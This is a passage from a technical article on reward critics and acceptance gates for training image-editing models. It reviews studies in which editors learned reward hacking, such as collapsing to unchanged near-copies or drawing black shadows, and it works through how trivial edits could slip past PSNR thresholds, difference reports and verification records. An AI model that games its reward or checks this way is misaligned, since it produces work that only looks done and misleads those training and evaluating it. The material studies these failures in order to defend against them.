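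Thawkar and colleagues don't state how many controls of each kind they used, but the number can be estimated from their percentages. They report acceptance of valid edits for seven versions of the gate, including the five above, and 105 is the smallest number of valid edits that fits all seven rounded figures. If each valid edit had one control of each kind, there were also 105 unchanged images, and the gate's true acceptance rate for them could be as high as 2.9%. The control results are weaker evidence of the number of controls, because 4.8% could be 5 out of 105 or 1 out of 21. With only 21 unchanged images, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

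A rate of 2.9% could still matter. If all four candidates for a request were unchanged and the gate judged them independently, at least one would pass in about 11% of such requests.

The limits are wider for any single category. If the probe set contained 105 unchanged images spread evenly over the seven edit types in the ranking test, only 15 would be object removals. Zero acceptances out of 15 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 18%. Extra critic calls on the same 15 images wouldn't narrow that range, because they measure the critic's noise and add no new images.

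The 3/n rule also assumes that future images resemble the controls. But training pushes the editor towards any images that pass, whether or not they resemble the controls, so even 3,000 rejected copies would give no assurance about a shortcut that the builder didn't think to include.

### The price of rejecting good edits

Thawkar and colleagues justify the strict setting by pointing out that every accepted candidate becomes training data. The argument is sound for that use, since rejecting a good edit mostly wastes computation, while accepting a bad one trains the editor to repeat it.

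The gate wastes a larger share of the training examples for hard requests, which the editor most needs to learn from. If candidates succeed independently and the gate accepts half of the good ones, an editor that succeeds half the time would produce at least one good candidate among four on 94% of requests, and at least one accepted good candidate on 68%. For an editor that succeeds a tenth of the time, the figures are 34% and 19%. In practice, before planner training, only 12.5% of source images had any candidate that passed.

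Rejecting good edits affects a user waiting for a finished picture more directly. If the editor succeeds on 75% of attempts and is allowed three, a gate that accepts every good edit would let the user receive one 98% of the time. If the gate accepts only half of the good edits, that falls to 76%. The remaining users are told that the job failed or needs review, even though the system may have produced what they asked for.

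The gate could be this strict and still work as a reward in reinforcement learning. With a = 0.505, the pessimistic f = 0.029 and no botched attempts passing, a real attempt has a higher expected reward than a copy whenever the editor succeeds more than about 6% of the time.

Which good edits the gate rejects matters more than its overall acceptance rate. A gate that accepts 50.5% of valid edits could be passing about half of every category, or nearly all colour changes and hardly any removals. A gate of the second kind would steer training towards colour changes, as the looser self-training loop described earlier did. The acceptance rate for valid edits therefore needs to be broken down by edit type as much as the results for the controls do.

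Some of the strictness in Rubric-CEPR also appears unnecessary for rejecting these controls. Without the object detector, the gate accepted 68.6% of valid edits and still rejected every control. A builder might reasonably drop the detector, though it could catch failures that this probe set lacks, such as an added object of the wrong type. A builder who chooses the best-performing version of the gate after seeing the results also needs fresh controls to confirm the choice, because that version may have done well by chance.

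Raising a threshold can be similarly wasteful. *NoHumansRequired* (Kuprashevich, Alekseenko and colleagues) generates training data and keeps only items that a validator scores at least 4.7 out of 5 for both instruction following and appearance. When three raters checked 1,000 random items, the validator's remaining mistakes often had very high scores, so raising the threshold to 4.8 would have shrunk the dataset while removing almost no further errors.

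They also audited 300 accepted edits without telling the raters where the edits came from. Deletions had left small remnants in 3.3% of them, and 4.3% had flaws in difficult removals. An audit like this finds failures that nobody thought to build into a probe set. But its percentages describe the mix of edits that one editor produced and can change if the editor changes, so it works best alongside the controls.

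### Partial edits get through where unchanged ones do not

Rubric-CEPR's three kinds of control don't include partial edits such as the blurred sign, so its zeros don't apply to them, and this omission could be serious. Yang and colleagues tested the judge prompt from PSBench, a benchmark of Photoshop tasks, on 60 tasks with five open models. Some tasks named the tools and values, and others only described the desired look. The judge did not see the correct result.

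| Image shown to the judge | Accepted, explicit tasks | Accepted, vague tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct result | 82% | 86% |
| Half strength | 45% | 64% |
| Triple strength | 52% | 63% |
| Opposite edit | 25% | 26% |
| Crude global adjustment | 42% | 32% |
| Unchanged source | 3% | 8% |

On the vague tasks, this judge accepted 64% of the half-finished edits and 86% of the completed ones. Training an editor on these verdicts would give it some incentive to make a visible change, but much less to make the right amount of it. The editor could even do the opposite of what was requested and pass a quarter of the time. A builder who tested only unchanged images would miss these problems and conclude that the judge was close to safe.

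The gate's accuracy also depends on the model behind the prompt. In a second test, on 56 tasks in the photo editor darktable, GLM-5.3 accepted 16% of unchanged images when the instruction gave exact values, and Qwen3.5 accepted none. GLM-5.3 accepted 98% of half-strength edits and 98% of correct ones, while Qwen3.5 accepted 59% and 88%. If a builder swaps the model, the old probe results no longer apply, even if the prompt stays the same.

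### Why a minimum-change rule is not enough

The cheapest defence against unchanged images is to measure the difference from the source and reject anything too similar. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For ordinary images with brightness levels from 0 to 255, it is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the two images' pixel values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the images are more similar. If the images are identical, the MSE is zero and the PSNR is infinite.

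One cutoff in use for photo-retouching data discards any pair above 35 dB as too similar for a meaningful edit to have happened. That is sensible for photographs that people edited for their own purposes, since none of them was trying to get past the filter. An editor in training is under exactly that pressure. Suppose it leaves the sign on the wall and adds 5 levels to every pixel, with none bright enough to hit the ceiling of 255. The MSE is 5² = 25, so

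PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(65,025 / 25) ≈ 34.2 dB

The picture meets the limit, although the change is 2% of the brightness range and many viewers would not notice it. Adding 4 levels gives 36.1 dB and fails.

Lowering the cutoff forces an agent to brighten the copy more, but it also rejects more correct edits that should be small. The 35 dB rule already rejects some of these. Removing a plaque that covers 1% of the frame and differs from the wall by 40 levels also gives 36.1 dB, so the rule would discard a perfect edit and keep the brightened copy.

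Kuprashevich and colleagues use a more careful rule. They mark every pixel that changed by more than 40 levels, find the largest connected patch of marked pixels, and discard the edit if that patch holds less than 0.5% of all the marked pixels. They report that this works better than a plain difference threshold, and it should catch noise scattered across the frame. But the rule measures only how concentrated the change is, not its size or relevance. A single altered dot on an otherwise untouched photograph forms a patch containing 100% of the marked pixels, so it passes. In their pipeline, the edit would still have to meet the two score thresholds.

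The PSBench results suggest that a critic may accept crude edits that pass a minimum-change rule. On explicit tasks the judge accepted 3% of unchanged images and 42% of crude global adjustments. Some of those adjustments may have been nearly right, because many of the requests concern colour or brightness, but no global adjustment can satisfy a request such as removing a sign. A builder who adds a minimum-change rule should therefore also add controls designed to pass it, including the photograph brightened by 5 levels and the photograph with one dot changed, and report their acceptance rates separately from the exact copy's.

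## Giving the critic evidence of what changed

A minimum-change rule measures how much an image changed, but a critic must also identify what changed and whether the request called for it. Many critics have only the two images and the instruction to work from.

### Why a single score misses trivial edits

The untouched photograph of the shop sign is a clean picture of a wall, so a critic that makes little use of the source image will detect no visible flaws in it.

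Long, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialReward*, found signs that critics neglect the source image. They measured attention, the internal weights that govern how much each part of the input influences the output, on 776 edits. A baseline critic's attention to the source image was concentrated on a few uninformative positions, a pattern they call attention collapse. Its concentration index was 0.84, compared with 0.37 for a critic trained to locate the edit before scoring it. They argue that attention collapse leads the critic to assess one image instead of comparing two. In one example, the critic failed to detect that the editor had removed a doctor's mask and changed the patient's pose. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a model relies on, but the example fits the explanation.

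Whether the critic needs the source image to catch an unchanged photograph depends on the request. For "remove the sign from the wall", the output alone is enough, because the sign is still there. For "make the wall brighter" or "move the bench to the left", the critic also needs the source, which shows how bright the wall was or where the bench stood. To score consistency, the critic needs the source for every request.

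A single score also mixes up different failures. A 6 out of 10 could mean that the sign is half gone, or that the sign is gone and so is the window. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) instead asks the critic for two lists: requested changes that are missing, and visible changes that nobody requested.

Training a critic on edits doesn't necessarily fix this. *EditReward* (2025) reports that its reward model for editing sometimes favours vivid colour and excessive brightness, and sometimes gives high scores to edits that badly altered the background. With a critic like that, slightly brightening an otherwise unedited photograph might raise its score.

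### Listing the differences before scoring

In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao and colleagues noticed that vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, are better at describing the differences between two images than at grading an edit. Their framework, called FIRM (Faithful Image Reward Modeling), therefore describes first and grades second:

1. A model compares the source with the edited image. One prompt asks for the obvious differences, and another asks for all the detailed ones, including quantity, shape, texture and position. Together the answers form a difference report.
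2. A second model receives the report, both images and the instruction. It scores execution while ignoring unrequested changes, and scores consistency by counting only unrequested changes.

For an exact copy of the sign photograph, the report should be empty. The copy should then get a 1 for execution, the lowest grade, because no requested change is visible, but its consistency score stays at 5. Listing the differences can correct the execution score, but the consistency score still rewards inaction.

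The consistency rubric also requires the critic to disregard small differences in lighting and contrast, so the slightly brightened photograph should get a 5 too. An edit with one significant unintended change gets a 4. If the editor removes the sign and the window beside it, the edit can score 5 for execution and 4 for consistency, which is enough to pass the simple gate from the first worked example.

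Zhao and colleagues use the difference reports only to produce training data, about 370,000 scored examples. When their trained critic, FIRM-Edit-8B, scores an edit, it receives the two images and the instruction but no report, so it has to compare the images itself. A builder who wants an explicit list of differences during scoring has to run both stages on every edit, which requires extra calls.

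The training data may also contain few unchanged images. Because edits with low execution scores were scarce, Zhao and colleagues rewrote some instructions so they no longer matched the edits. In the resulting examples, the editor changed the wrong thing rather than leaving the image unchanged.

### What FIRM-Bench measures

FIRM-Bench compares critics' scores with those of human experts, using 301 edits scored for execution and 256 for consistency. The measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the critic's score and the expert's on a scale from 1 to 5. The last row of the table shows the error for an imaginary critic that always answers 4, calculated from the benchmark's published score counts.

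| Critic | Execution error | Consistency error | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| Always answers 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Training Qwen3-VL-8B into FIRM-Edit-8B reduced its overall error by more than a quarter. On execution, FIRM-Edit-8B matches Gemini-3-Pro and clearly beats an open model with far more parameters. The results don't show how much the difference reports contributed, because they compare finished critics rather than the same critic trained with and without reports.

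A low average error on the consistency part of the benchmark doesn't establish that a critic can detect unwanted changes. Most of the experts' consistency scores are between 3 and 5, so a critic that always answered 4 would have an error of 0.76, barely worse than FIRM-Edit-8B's 0.73. That critic would be useless as a reward because it couldn't rank one edit above another.

FIRM-Bench also doesn't show whether a critic rejects trivial edits. An unchanged photograph deserves the lowest execution score, which experts gave to only 10 of the 301 edits. If a critic gave all ten a 5, its average error would rise by 4 × 10/301, or about 0.13. A critic could therefore score respectably on the benchmark while accepting every unchanged image.

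Some evidence suggests that the better critic also trains a better editor. Zhao and colleagues trained the same editor against three critics and measured its overall score on GEdit-Bench. From a starting score of 7.54, the editor gained 0.30 with FIRM-Edit-8B, 0.15 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.11 with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. These gains are small, but they suggest that a bigger general-purpose critic isn't necessarily better.

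### How far to trust a list of differences

A difference-first critic depends on the model that lists the differences. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,756 questions about pairs of similar images. Each question offers one real difference, two plausible false ones and the option "no difference". Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 89.6%.

The weaker models often missed changes in the look of the whole image. On questions about overall colour, noise, texture and illumination, three small open models chose "no difference" 51% to 81% of the time. Even Grok 4.3, a large commercial model, identified only 5.3% of changes in noise or resolution, though it identified 96.4% of changes in motion.

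Removing a sign falls in the category of things appearing or disappearing, where the best model scored only 79.6%. Part of that score may come from how the answer options were written. A baseline that Wan and colleagues tested scored 61.2% in this category using only the options' capitalization and punctuation, without the images.

A missed difference can help or harm, depending on the edit. If the list leaves out a faint brightening, the critic finds no change and correctly rejects the photograph with the sign still in it. If the list leaves out the smear where the bricks should continue, the critic finds only that the sign is gone and accepts a botched edit. If the request was for subtle skin smoothing, a missed difference makes the critic reject a good edit. In one *VDiff-Bench* example, the second image is smoother than the first, and four of the five models shown answered that there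 was no difference.

When a photograph hasn't changed, the dangerous mistake is for the describing model to report a change. *VDiff-Bench* can't measure how often models do this, because every pair contains a real difference. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work in which critics frequently invented changes. Before relying on a difference list, a builder should therefore run the describing model on pairs of exact copies and count how often it reports a change.

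Another way to direct the critic's attention is to have it locate the edit first. The *SpatialReward* critic draws boxes around the edited objects, refers to those boxes in its reasoning and only then gives a score. Long and colleagues tested this on pairs of edits for which people had stated a preference. Before any reinforcement learning of the critic, accuracy was 74.3% without boxes, 76.1% with boxes and 77.8% when the reasoning also referred to them. The gains are modest, perhaps because a box marks where the critic should look but not what it should find there.

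### Why the critic can't simply prefer small changes

Xu and colleagues built the EditAgent benchmark to find out which critics pick usable edits. It has 600 sets, 20 for each of 30 edit types, and every set contains a source image, an instruction and two to four candidate edits. Five professional retouchers looked at each set together, without knowing which tool had made which candidate, and marked every candidate they considered usable. A critic scores a hit when its top choice is one of the marked candidates.

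The tests of critics use 515 sets of candidate edits, each with at least one usable edit. Picking at random would score 59.3%, because many sets have several usable candidates and in 119 sets every candidate is usable. An accuracy of 71.6% is therefore only 12.3 percentage points better than guessing.

One of the critics was CLIP-I, the similarity selector mentioned earlier. CLIP is a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, and CLIP-I measures how closely the numbers for the edited image match those for the source. It doesn't use the edit instruction, yet it outperformed the other critics on photometric edits, such as changes to brightness or saturation, and on enhancement edits, such as sharpening and denoising. It did no better than chance on style and geometry edits.

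Enhancement edits probably fail most often by changing too much. In 72.5% of the enhancement sets, only specialised tools produced usable results. A specialised tool such as a sharpening filter leaves the content of the picture alone, while a general-purpose editor may redraw it. Choosing the candidate closest to the source therefore tends to avoid overdone edits. When the request is to turn a photograph into a line drawing or to zoom out, the closest candidate is more likely to be the one that changed too little.

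Reversing the preference wouldn't help, since a critic that favoured large changes would choose the overdone sharpening. No fixed preference about the amount of change suits every request, because the right amount depends on the request.

CLIP-I also did well partly because the candidates came from tools used to carry out the request, so the one closest to the source was usually a careful attempt. Adding an exact copy of the source to each set would spoil those results, even on enhancement edits.

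### Comparing candidates side by side

A critic that scores candidates separately has to apply the same standard in every call. Xu and colleagues instead show the critic all the candidates for a request in a single call. They then add a verification record, a set of measurements and images that software prepares for each candidate. The table gives the percentage of sets in which Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose vision-language model, chose a usable edit.

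| Edit group | One at a time | Side by side | Side by side with records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style and effects | 84.4 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| Content | 81.7 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| Scene | 67.5 | 72.0 | 81.9 |
| Photometric | 54.2 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| Geometry | 66.4 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| Enhancement | 65.0 | 36.8 | 80.3 |
| All | 71.6 | 73.6 | 81.3 |

Comparison helped most on geometry, where the candidates differ in obvious ways. On enhancement, it cut accuracy from 65.0% to 36.8%. The benchmark has at most 40 enhancement sets, but a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller drop on photometric edits could be due to chance, though it left the critic slightly below the 49% or so that random choice scores there.

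The drop probably occurred because the candidate with the most visible change stands out when several appear together. It occurred even though the critic had instructions to favour neither more nor less change, whether it saw the candidates separately or together. The verification records more than reversed the drop.

On another benchmark, side-by-side comparison appeared to help much more. It raised three general-purpose models' accuracy at predicting which of two edits people preferred from 71.7–73.8% to 85.2–86.1%. Part of that gain may come from the scoring rule, because critics that judged one edit at a time gave whole-number scores and the benchmark counted every tie as wrong. In the test with the retouchers' labels, ties earned partial credit, and comparison added only 2 points overall.

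Comparison also can't replace an absolute standard, because one candidate comes first even when all of them are trivial edits. Long and colleagues raise a related objection to training on rankings: reinforcement learning needs a score for each output, and a ranking doesn't supply one. EditAgent deals with this by asking for a verdict and a score for each candidate in the same call as the ranking. Those verdicts might still depend on the other candidates, since an untouched photograph could look better next to two ruined ones than it would alone. A builder can check this by placing the same unchanged image among good candidates and then among bad ones.

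### What a verification record contains

Software computes the record from the pixels of the source and the candidate, in the same way for every candidate. It contains:

- the share of the frame that visibly changed
- a change map, which is black where nothing changed and brighter where the difference is larger
- for a local request, a before-and-after close-up of the region that the request names
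- measurements suited to the request, such as brightness and colour shift for a change of tone, sharpness and noise for a restoration, or magnification for a zoom
- the checks that the candidate has passed, and the properties that the critic still has to judge by eye

The measure of visible change uses a colour scale based on how different colours look to people, and counts a pixel as changed if it moves by more than 8 units. Adding 5 brightness levels to every pixel of a mid-grey wall moves each one by only about 2 units, so the record would show almost none of the frame as changed. Correctly removing the plaque, which covers 1% of the frame and differs from the wall by 40 levels, would register as a change of about 1%. The 35 dB rule gave the opposite result, treating the brightened wall as changed and the plaque removal as unchanged.

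A larger trivial edit, such as adding 25 levels, would cross the threshold almost everywhere. The change map would be bright across the whole frame, even though the request concerned one small sign, and the close-up would show the sign still there.

Adding records improved all seven general-purpose models that Xu and colleagues tried, by 6.3 to 9.3 points. All seven beat the 74.8% of EditScore-72B, the best of the critics trained specifically for editing, but only when they had records. This doesn't prove that records are better than training, because the trained critics scored candidates separately and without records. Nobody has tested how much a trained critic would gain from the same evidence.

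The complete system also improved. EdiVal is a benchmark of three-turn editing sessions, scored from 0 to 100 by its own models. On this benchmark, side-by-side comparison raised the score after the third turn from 52.4 to 53.2, and records raised it to 55.5. This result is more convincing than a rise in the system's pass rate would be, because EditAgent's critic had no part in the scoring.

A record of what changed can be accurate and still compare the candidate with the wrong starting point. In a session with several edits, each edit starts from the previous result, so a critic that sees only the images before and after the latest edit may not notice that it has undone an earlier one. In one example, the first edit frosted a window, and the second, requested to add daylight, made the glass clear. EditAgent therefore runs a separate check after each turn, comparing the current image with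 the original and with earlier results.

The main question about a gate is how often it rejects everything when it should, and these tests don't measure that. Xu and colleagues excluded the sets with no usable candidate, so the 81.3% measures only how well the critic chooses when there is something good to choose. The benchmark also has no deliberately unchanged images. A builder who adopts verification records therefore still has to run the probe set on the critic, with its records attached, to find out how often it passes trivial edits.

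### What code can check and what someone has to see

Code reliably answers questions that have an exact answer in the pixels. How much it can determine depends on the tool that made the edit. The table lists some of EditAgent's tools.

| Tool | What code can establish | What still needs visual judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose editor | Nothing | The requested change, preservation and realism |
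| Object removal tool | The image has kept its size | The object and its attached parts are gone, and the background is convincing |
| Recolouring inside a mask | Pixels outside the mask's soft edge are unchanged | The colour is right, covers the object and leaves no visible seam |
| Brightness and contrast adjustment | Each requested quantity moved in the right direction | The amount suits the request |
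| Flip or quarter turn | The result is an exact rearrangement of the source pixels | The direction is right |

Code helps least with edits like the sign removal. It can confirm that the removal tool returned an image of the right size, but not that the sign and its shadow are gone. Consistent with this, records made no real difference on content edits, which include removals; accuracy went from 87.1% to 86.4%. Records helped most on enhancement and photometric edits, where a number can reveal a difference that is hard to see.

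A check can also pass when no edit happened. An untouched photograph, for example, satisfies "unchanged outside the mask." EditAgent's critic is therefore instructed that well-preserved surroundings don't make up for an incomplete edit.

### Satisfying the measurement without doing the edit

Xu and colleagues don't use their critic as a reward in reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether an editor would learn to game these measurements. The cases below are inferences from how the measurements work.

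If the request is to brighten the photograph, the code check requires only that average brightness goes up. An edit that raises every pixel by one level passes, although nobody would see the difference. The critic then has to detect that the increase is far too small.

For sharpening, the record measures how abruptly brightness varies between neighbouring pixels. Fine grain raises that number, just as real detail does. The record also reports noise, which should expose added grain if the critic considers both numbers together.

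Painting the sign brick red would be harder to catch. The change map would show a change in the right place, the share of the image that changed would be about right, and the rest of the wall would be untouched. Only the close-up would show the outline of the painted sign, so the decision would depend on whether the critic can see it.

EditAgent limits the damage by using code checks only to reject candidates and leaving acceptance to the critic. A builder who instead rewards the editor for each measurement that moves in the right direction loses this protection, because the editor can earn the reward even if the sign is still on the wall.

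## Combining scores so that an unchanged image does not win

When a critic scores execution and consistency separately, the builder has to combine the two scores into one reward. Zhao and colleagues made the obvious choice and averaged the scores from their own critic, FIRM-Edit-8B, but the editor they were training almost stopped editing.

### Averaging the two scores

They rescaled both scores from the critic's 1–5 scale to a range from 0 to 1 and set

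R = 0.5 × consistency + 0.5 × execution

The editor produced 16 edits per request. Consistency was easier to raise than execution, so training on this reward led the editor to drift towards near-copies, as described earlier.

Suppose an unchanged photograph gets 0 for execution and 1 for consistency. Its reward is 0.50. A rough but real edit takes the sign down, leaves the bracket behind and alters the window, and gets 0.5 for execution and 0.4 for consistency. Its reward is 0.45, so training prefers the photograph with the sign still on the wall. (These scores are illustrative, as are those in the next table.)

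Zhao and colleagues then raised the weight on execution to 0.6 and lowered the weight on consistency to 0.4. In the example this is just enough, since the real edit now earns 0.46 and the copy 0.40. But a copy still wins whenever

(weight on execution) × E < (weight on consistency) × (1 − C)

where E and C are the real edit's scores. The left side is what the edit gains by carrying out the request, and the right side is what it loses by disturbing the rest of the picture. A weaker attempt, with 0.25 for execution and 0.5 for consistency, earns 0.35 under the new weights and loses to the copy again. If an attempt fails outright and disturbs anything at all, the copy beats it unless execution has all the weight, and then nothing protects the rest of the picture.

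### Making preservation count only when the edit happens

The replacement is a conditional reward:

R = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

An edit that carries out none of the instruction now scores 0, however well it preserves the picture. This table shows the scores under the three rules for the rough edit and the four outputs scored by hand at the start. The critic's scale is converted so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1.

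| Output | Execution | Consistency | Equal weights | 0.6 execution, 0.4 consistency | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign removed, bricks continue | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rough real edit | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Sign blurred | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Image unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Whole image slightly brighter | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0 |

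The conditional reward also moves the rough edit above the blurred sign, which both weighted sums had ranked higher.

The 0.6 inside the brackets keeps consistency from dominating. In a plain product, execution × consistency, doubling the consistency score doubles the reward. With the 0.6, doubling consistency from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the reward by only about a fifth. Thawkar and colleagues' plain product, described earlier, gave preservation too much weight, so multiplying scores is not enough protection by itself, and it also matters which score can bring the reward to zero.

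Zhao and colleagues compared the rules by training the same editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, with each one and scoring the results on two outside benchmarks, GEdit-Bench (out of 10) and ImgEdit (out of 5).

| Reward | GEdit-Bench, match to instruction | GEdit-Bench, picture quality | GEdit-Bench, overall | ImgEdit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (editor before training) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
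| Equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 execution, 0.4 consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Conditional | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

Weighting the scores equally lowered a good editor's score from 7.54 to 1.06 in only 150 training steps. After training, that editor had the highest picture quality in the table, presumably because an unedited photograph contains no editing flaws. A developer who monitored only picture quality would have thought this run the most successful.

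Zhao and colleagues say that changing the weights "slightly mitigated" the problem. The change recovered most of the loss in benchmark score, but the editor still scored worse than it had before training. They write in the main text that the copying shortcut survived, but in an appendix that the editor now paid too little attention to consistency. These could both be true, for different requests. When the editor is likely to do badly, copying still scores better than a real attempt. When it is likely to do well, the lower weight on consistency reduces the penalty for collateral damage.

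The conditional reward clearly prevented the collapse. Its benefit over leaving the editor unchanged is much smaller, and is mostly in picture quality (up 0.34) rather than instruction-following (up 0.10).

The reward curves fit this account. Zhao and colleagues report that only the conditional reward made reward rise steadily throughout training. That is weak evidence on its own, because the runs with general-purpose Qwen3-VL critics, described earlier, showed higher rewards than the run with FIRM-Edit-8B but smaller benchmark gains. The researchers attribute this to the general-purpose critics overlooking small changes and so scoring too generously.

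### Black shadows in text-to-image training

Zhao and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained a text-to-image model, which has no source image to copy. At first, they rewarded only instruction following. Training went as expected on long, detailed prompts, but on short prompts that only named objects, the model learned to draw a black shadow of each object. The shadows satisfied the wording of the prompt, and the reward did not require the picture to look good.

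Their repair has the same form as before, with more weight on the second score:

R = instruction following × (0.4 + 0.6 × quality)

This repair gives less protection than the one for editing. An unchanged photograph fails on execution, the score that multiplies everything else, so its reward falls to zero. A black shadow fails only on quality, so with 1 for instruction following and 0 for quality, it still earns 0.40. A proper picture with scores of 1 and 0.6 earns 0.76, but a mediocre one with 0.5 and 0.6 earns 0.38, less than the shadow. Such mediocre pictures may be rare where the shadows appeared, because short prompts are easy to follow.

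The researchers say that the new formula effectively reduces the behaviour. The trained generator improved on all their benchmarks, for example from 0.52 to 0.77 on GenEval, which mostly uses short prompts. But those results are for the whole method, and no comparison isolates the formula's effect. The lesson for builders is to find the score that a shortcut fails on and multiply the reward by that score.

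### Counting what is missing and what is unwanted

ARRO, the method in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, keeps the two kinds of failure apart for longer. It never asks the critic for a score. For each request it works as follows:

1. The editor produces 16 candidates, and a vision-language model makes the two lists described earlier for each one: missing changes and unrequested changes.
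2. A language model merges the lists from all 16 candidates into two shared checklists. It combines duplicates, such as "the wheels became silver" and "the rims changed color", splits entries that mix two problems, and removes unwanted changes that the instruction in fact implied.
3. The vision-language model goes back to each candidate and marks which items on the shared checklists apply to it. It can't add new ones.
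4. Each candidate gets two rewards: minus the number of missing changes, and minus the number of unwanted ones.

The shared checklists make the counts comparable. Without them, one candidate might lose three points for a smear that the critic described in three ways, while another loses one point for the same smear.

ARRO then normalises each reward separately, using the group's average and standard deviation as before, and adds the results with weights of 0.3 for missing changes and 0.7 for unwanted ones. Suppose missing changes vary between 0 and 1 in a group and unwanted changes between 0 and 10. If ARRO added the raw counts before normalising, unwanted changes would determine almost all of the differences in the combined score.

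The researchers trained FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor with 12 billion parameters, and measured its average EditScore (out of 10) on four benchmarks. They also trained versions with parts of the reward removed or replaced.

| Reward | Average EditScore |
| --- | --- |
| ARRO | 5.88 |
| None (editor before training) | 5.21 |
| ARRO without merging the lists | 4.96 |
| Both counts added before normalising | 4.35 |
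| Missing changes only | 4.09 |
| EditScore's own prompt-following and consistency scores | 3.78 |
| Unwanted changes only | about 0 |

Only the full method improved the editor. When the reward counted only missing changes, the editor made excessive changes and damaged the rest of the picture. When the reward counted only unwanted changes, the editor was producing pure noise by about step 170, rather than the unchanged photographs one might expect. By then the critic was marking no unwanted changes, which is plainly an error because noise replaces the whole picture. One possible cause is the instruction in the third step to mark an item as absent when in doubt.

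Training on EditScore's own scores lowered the overall EditScore to 3.78. The researchers give no cause for this fall and do not describe the edits. They object to numerical scores in general because the scores are noisy and the same number can mean different things for different images. To illustrate this, they used computer-generated scenes in which every requested recolouring had happened and nothing else had changed. EditScore's average consistency score still varied between 8.3 and 9.2 out of 10, while ARRO correctly counted no unwanted changes. This variation may contribute to the fall, but it seems too small to explain all of it.

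In a check of 600 edits, the editor trained on EditScore's scores changed pixels outside the target area 6.8% less than the untrained editor did. Ten people compared its edits with ARRO's on 60 examples. They preferred ARRO's in 61% of judgements and the other editor's in 23%, so the fall in its measured quality probably isn't a quirk of the metric. Both editors trained with the same separate normalisation, so normalisation alone can't make up for poor underlying scores.

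### Why separate normalisation doesn't rule out copying

ARRO's reward is not conditional, and an unchanged image can still get the highest score. Suppose a group has only four candidates for the sign, with the counts shown. The last two columns give the combined normalised score, first with equal weights and then with ARRO's.

| Candidate | Missing | Unwanted | Equal weights | 0.3 missing, 0.7 unwanted |
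| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image unchanged | 1 | 0 | +0.21 | +0.69 |
| Sign removed, wall smeared | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Sign removed, window gone, colours shifted | 0 | 2 | −0.21 | −0.69 |
| Sign still there, wall smeared | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.30 |

With ARRO's weights, training would reinforce the unchanged photograph most strongly.

This doesn't seem to have happened. EditScore's prompt-following score rose from 6.60 to 7.35 on average, while its consistency score barely moved, from 8.36 to 8.31. An editor that had learned to copy would tend to score lower on prompt-following and higher on consistency. FLUX.1 Kontext may have produced too few near-copies for training to reinforce. An editor that already returns many photographs untouched would be a harder test, and a builder starting from one should first check the weights on examples like these.

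The gains also varied by type of edit. ARRO improved 16 of the 18 types in one benchmark. Object removal was one of the two that got worse, falling from 5.85 to 5.62, but the benchmark has only 50 requests per type, so the drop could be due to chance.

The method uses a lot of compute. Each group of 16 candidates needs 33 model calls, which processed roughly 62,000 tokens and took about 16 seconds on the researchers' hardware.

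### Yes/no questions and agreed rankings

*ThinkRL-Edit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses requests that take some reasoning, such as showing what a scene will look like later. It identifies the same weakness in weighted sums.

One approach replaces the 1–5 rating for instruction following with a checklist. A language model writes yes/no questions for each source image and instruction, and a vision-language model answers them. The score is the share of yes answers, so a partly successful edit earns partial credit. If the instruction is to remove a sign from a brick wall, the questions might be whether the sign, its bracket and its shadow are gone, and whether the bricks continue where the sign was.

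Questions about preservation belong in the consistency score, because an unchanged copy would pass them. If the instruction-following checklist had four questions about the removal and four about whether the window, door, pavement and sky were still there, an unchanged photograph would get half marks.

To combine instruction following with consistency and picture quality, Li and colleagues rank the candidates on all three and train only on those that form one consistent order. Take three candidates with invented scores:

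| Candidate | Instruction | Consistency | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Unchanged image | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Edit A beats edit B on every score, so the two can be ranked consistently. The unchanged image is worst on one score and best on the others, so it can't be ranked consistently against either edit. If training keeps only A and B, the model learns to prefer A and learns nothing from the unchanged image, which is neither rewarded nor penalized.

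An ablation on KRIS-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, separates the effects of the two ideas. Scores are out of 100.

| Training | Instruction following | Consistency | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.68 | 75.60 | 95.34 |
| 1–5 rating, weighted average | 64.28 | 77.13 | 96.58 |
| Checklist, weighted average | 68.04 | 78.81 | 96.51 |
| Checklist, agreed ranking | 71.16 | 77.52 | 97.12 |

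The checklist raised instruction following by 3.8 points and the ranking raised it by another 3.1, while consistency fell by 1.3 points. One would expect this if the weighted average had been favouring preservation too much.

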